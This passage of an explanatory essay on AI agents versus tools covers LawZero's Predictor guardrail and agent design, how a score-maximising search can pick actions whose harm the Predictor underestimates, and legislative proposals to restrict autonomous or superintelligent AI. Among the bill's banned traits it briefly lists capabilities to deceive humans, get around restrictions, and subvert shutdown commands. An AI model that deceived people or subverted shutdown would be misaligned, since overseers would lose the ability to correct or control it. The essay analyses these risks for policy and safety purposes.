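Newer figures show no general shift from asking to doing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same categories to conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of doing stayed roughly stable over time except in Nigeria, where it rose. Conversations about programming and translation leaned strongly towards doing, while those about health, money and current affairs leaned towards asking. The patient's question is therefore typical of health conversations, in which people still mostly want an answer.

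Message counts are a poor measure of agent use, however, because one short request can start days of work. The clearest growth is in software, where METR's time horizons have risen steeply since early 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

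This pattern fits Gwern's argument. A programmer can run automated tests on an agent's code within seconds, so human approval is often the slowest step. Nobody can test a change in a patient's medication that quickly or safely.

### A predictor inside an agent

LawZero's plans have also moved toward agents. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that earlier presentations had focused heavily on systems without goals, while the world was demanding agents. LawZero still intends to begin with a guardrail for other companies' agents, but it then plans to build an agent out of the Predictor.

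The method is to ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program can ask this about each available action and carry out the one with the highest probability. This program is Karnofsky's planner, except that its last line takes the action instead of reporting it. The Predictor may still have no preference about the result, but the program chooses actions for their expected effects, so the whole system is an agent.

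The choice of score also matters. Suppose one action has a 95% chance of achieving the user's goal and a 4% chance of causing harm, while another has an 85% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the chance of achieving the goal safely is about 91% for the first action and 85% for the second. A program that maximises this number picks the first action, which is 40 times as likely to cause harm, so it needs a separate limit on harm, like the guardrail's threshold.

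Searching through many actions creates a further problem, because the search tends to select actions whose danger the Predictor underestimates. An error that would rarely matter in answers to patients could then determine what the agent does. Bengio expects that modified training and the same kind of mathematics can give the agent similar safety guarantees, but the 2026 theorem doesn't provide them because it excludes agents that developers build around the Predictor.

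Critics doubt that the approach would work as well in practice as in theory. They also think it may arrive too late, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million at the time of the interview, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions.

Bengio replies that the design can reuse most existing techniques and data. In his view, companies have ignored it because they are preoccupied with short-term competition and because the mathematics wasn't yet public. He also argues that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies trying an approach that offers no guarantee. These are good reasons to fund the work, but they don't show that it will be ready in time. LawZero doesn't plan to demonstrate its first products until 2027, and METR's estimate suggests that competitors are speeding up.

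This objection applies less to the guardrail, because it can be added to models that other companies have already paid to build. But the guardrail would still have to analyze a stronger agent's plans well enough to predict the harm they might do.

### Should the law keep AI as a tool?

Some people want governments to stop the drift towards agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Aguirre favours building powerful tools that lack at least one of these, and making developers strictly liable for systems that have all three. A drug-interaction checker lacks generality, and a medical chatbot that only answers questions lacks autonomy, so both would face lighter rules.

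This proposal would change the pharmacy's calculation above by making mistakes with agents more expensive. Its weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. A customer could buy a highly capable chatbot as a tool and attach a timer or a scaffold the same afternoon, so the rules would have to cover how people run systems as well as how companies sell them.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues instead that present AI is a tool, whatever people call it. The essay responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions by itself. For Margaryan, an agent must act with forethought and intention, and be able to regulate and reflect on itself, which machines can't currently do. This view keeps responsibility with people. But by this standard, a program that orders medicines all night without supervision is also a tool, so calling a program a tool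 doesn't help people decide which programs to allow. Margaryan does warn against depending too much on AI tools, which is the same danger that controllers pose.

In the United States, the most sweeping proposal regulates capability and not autonomy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover two kinds of system:

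- systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
- systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department has set rules.

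Sanders does mention autonomy when explaining the bill, worrying that superintelligence "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the bill's definition would cover a sufficiently capable oracle even if it only printed text, and would not cover a driverless car, which is highly autonomous but narrow.

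The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Reason adds the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. None of these is autonomy, although most would be more useful to an agent than to an oracle. The summary comes closest to addressing autonomy where it calls for the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

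Reason magazine objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, since its sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

Two other American proposals do mention autonomy. A 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up government testing of advanced systems. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Fines for deploying a system without complying would start at $1 million a day. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines AI to include systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". A system can also qualify by learning from data, so the definition doesn't require autonomy.

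Neither proposal is law, but the European Union's AI Act is, and it counts a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. An informer would be a difficult case for any of these texts, because it runs all day without anyone asking it anything, but a person still takes every action.
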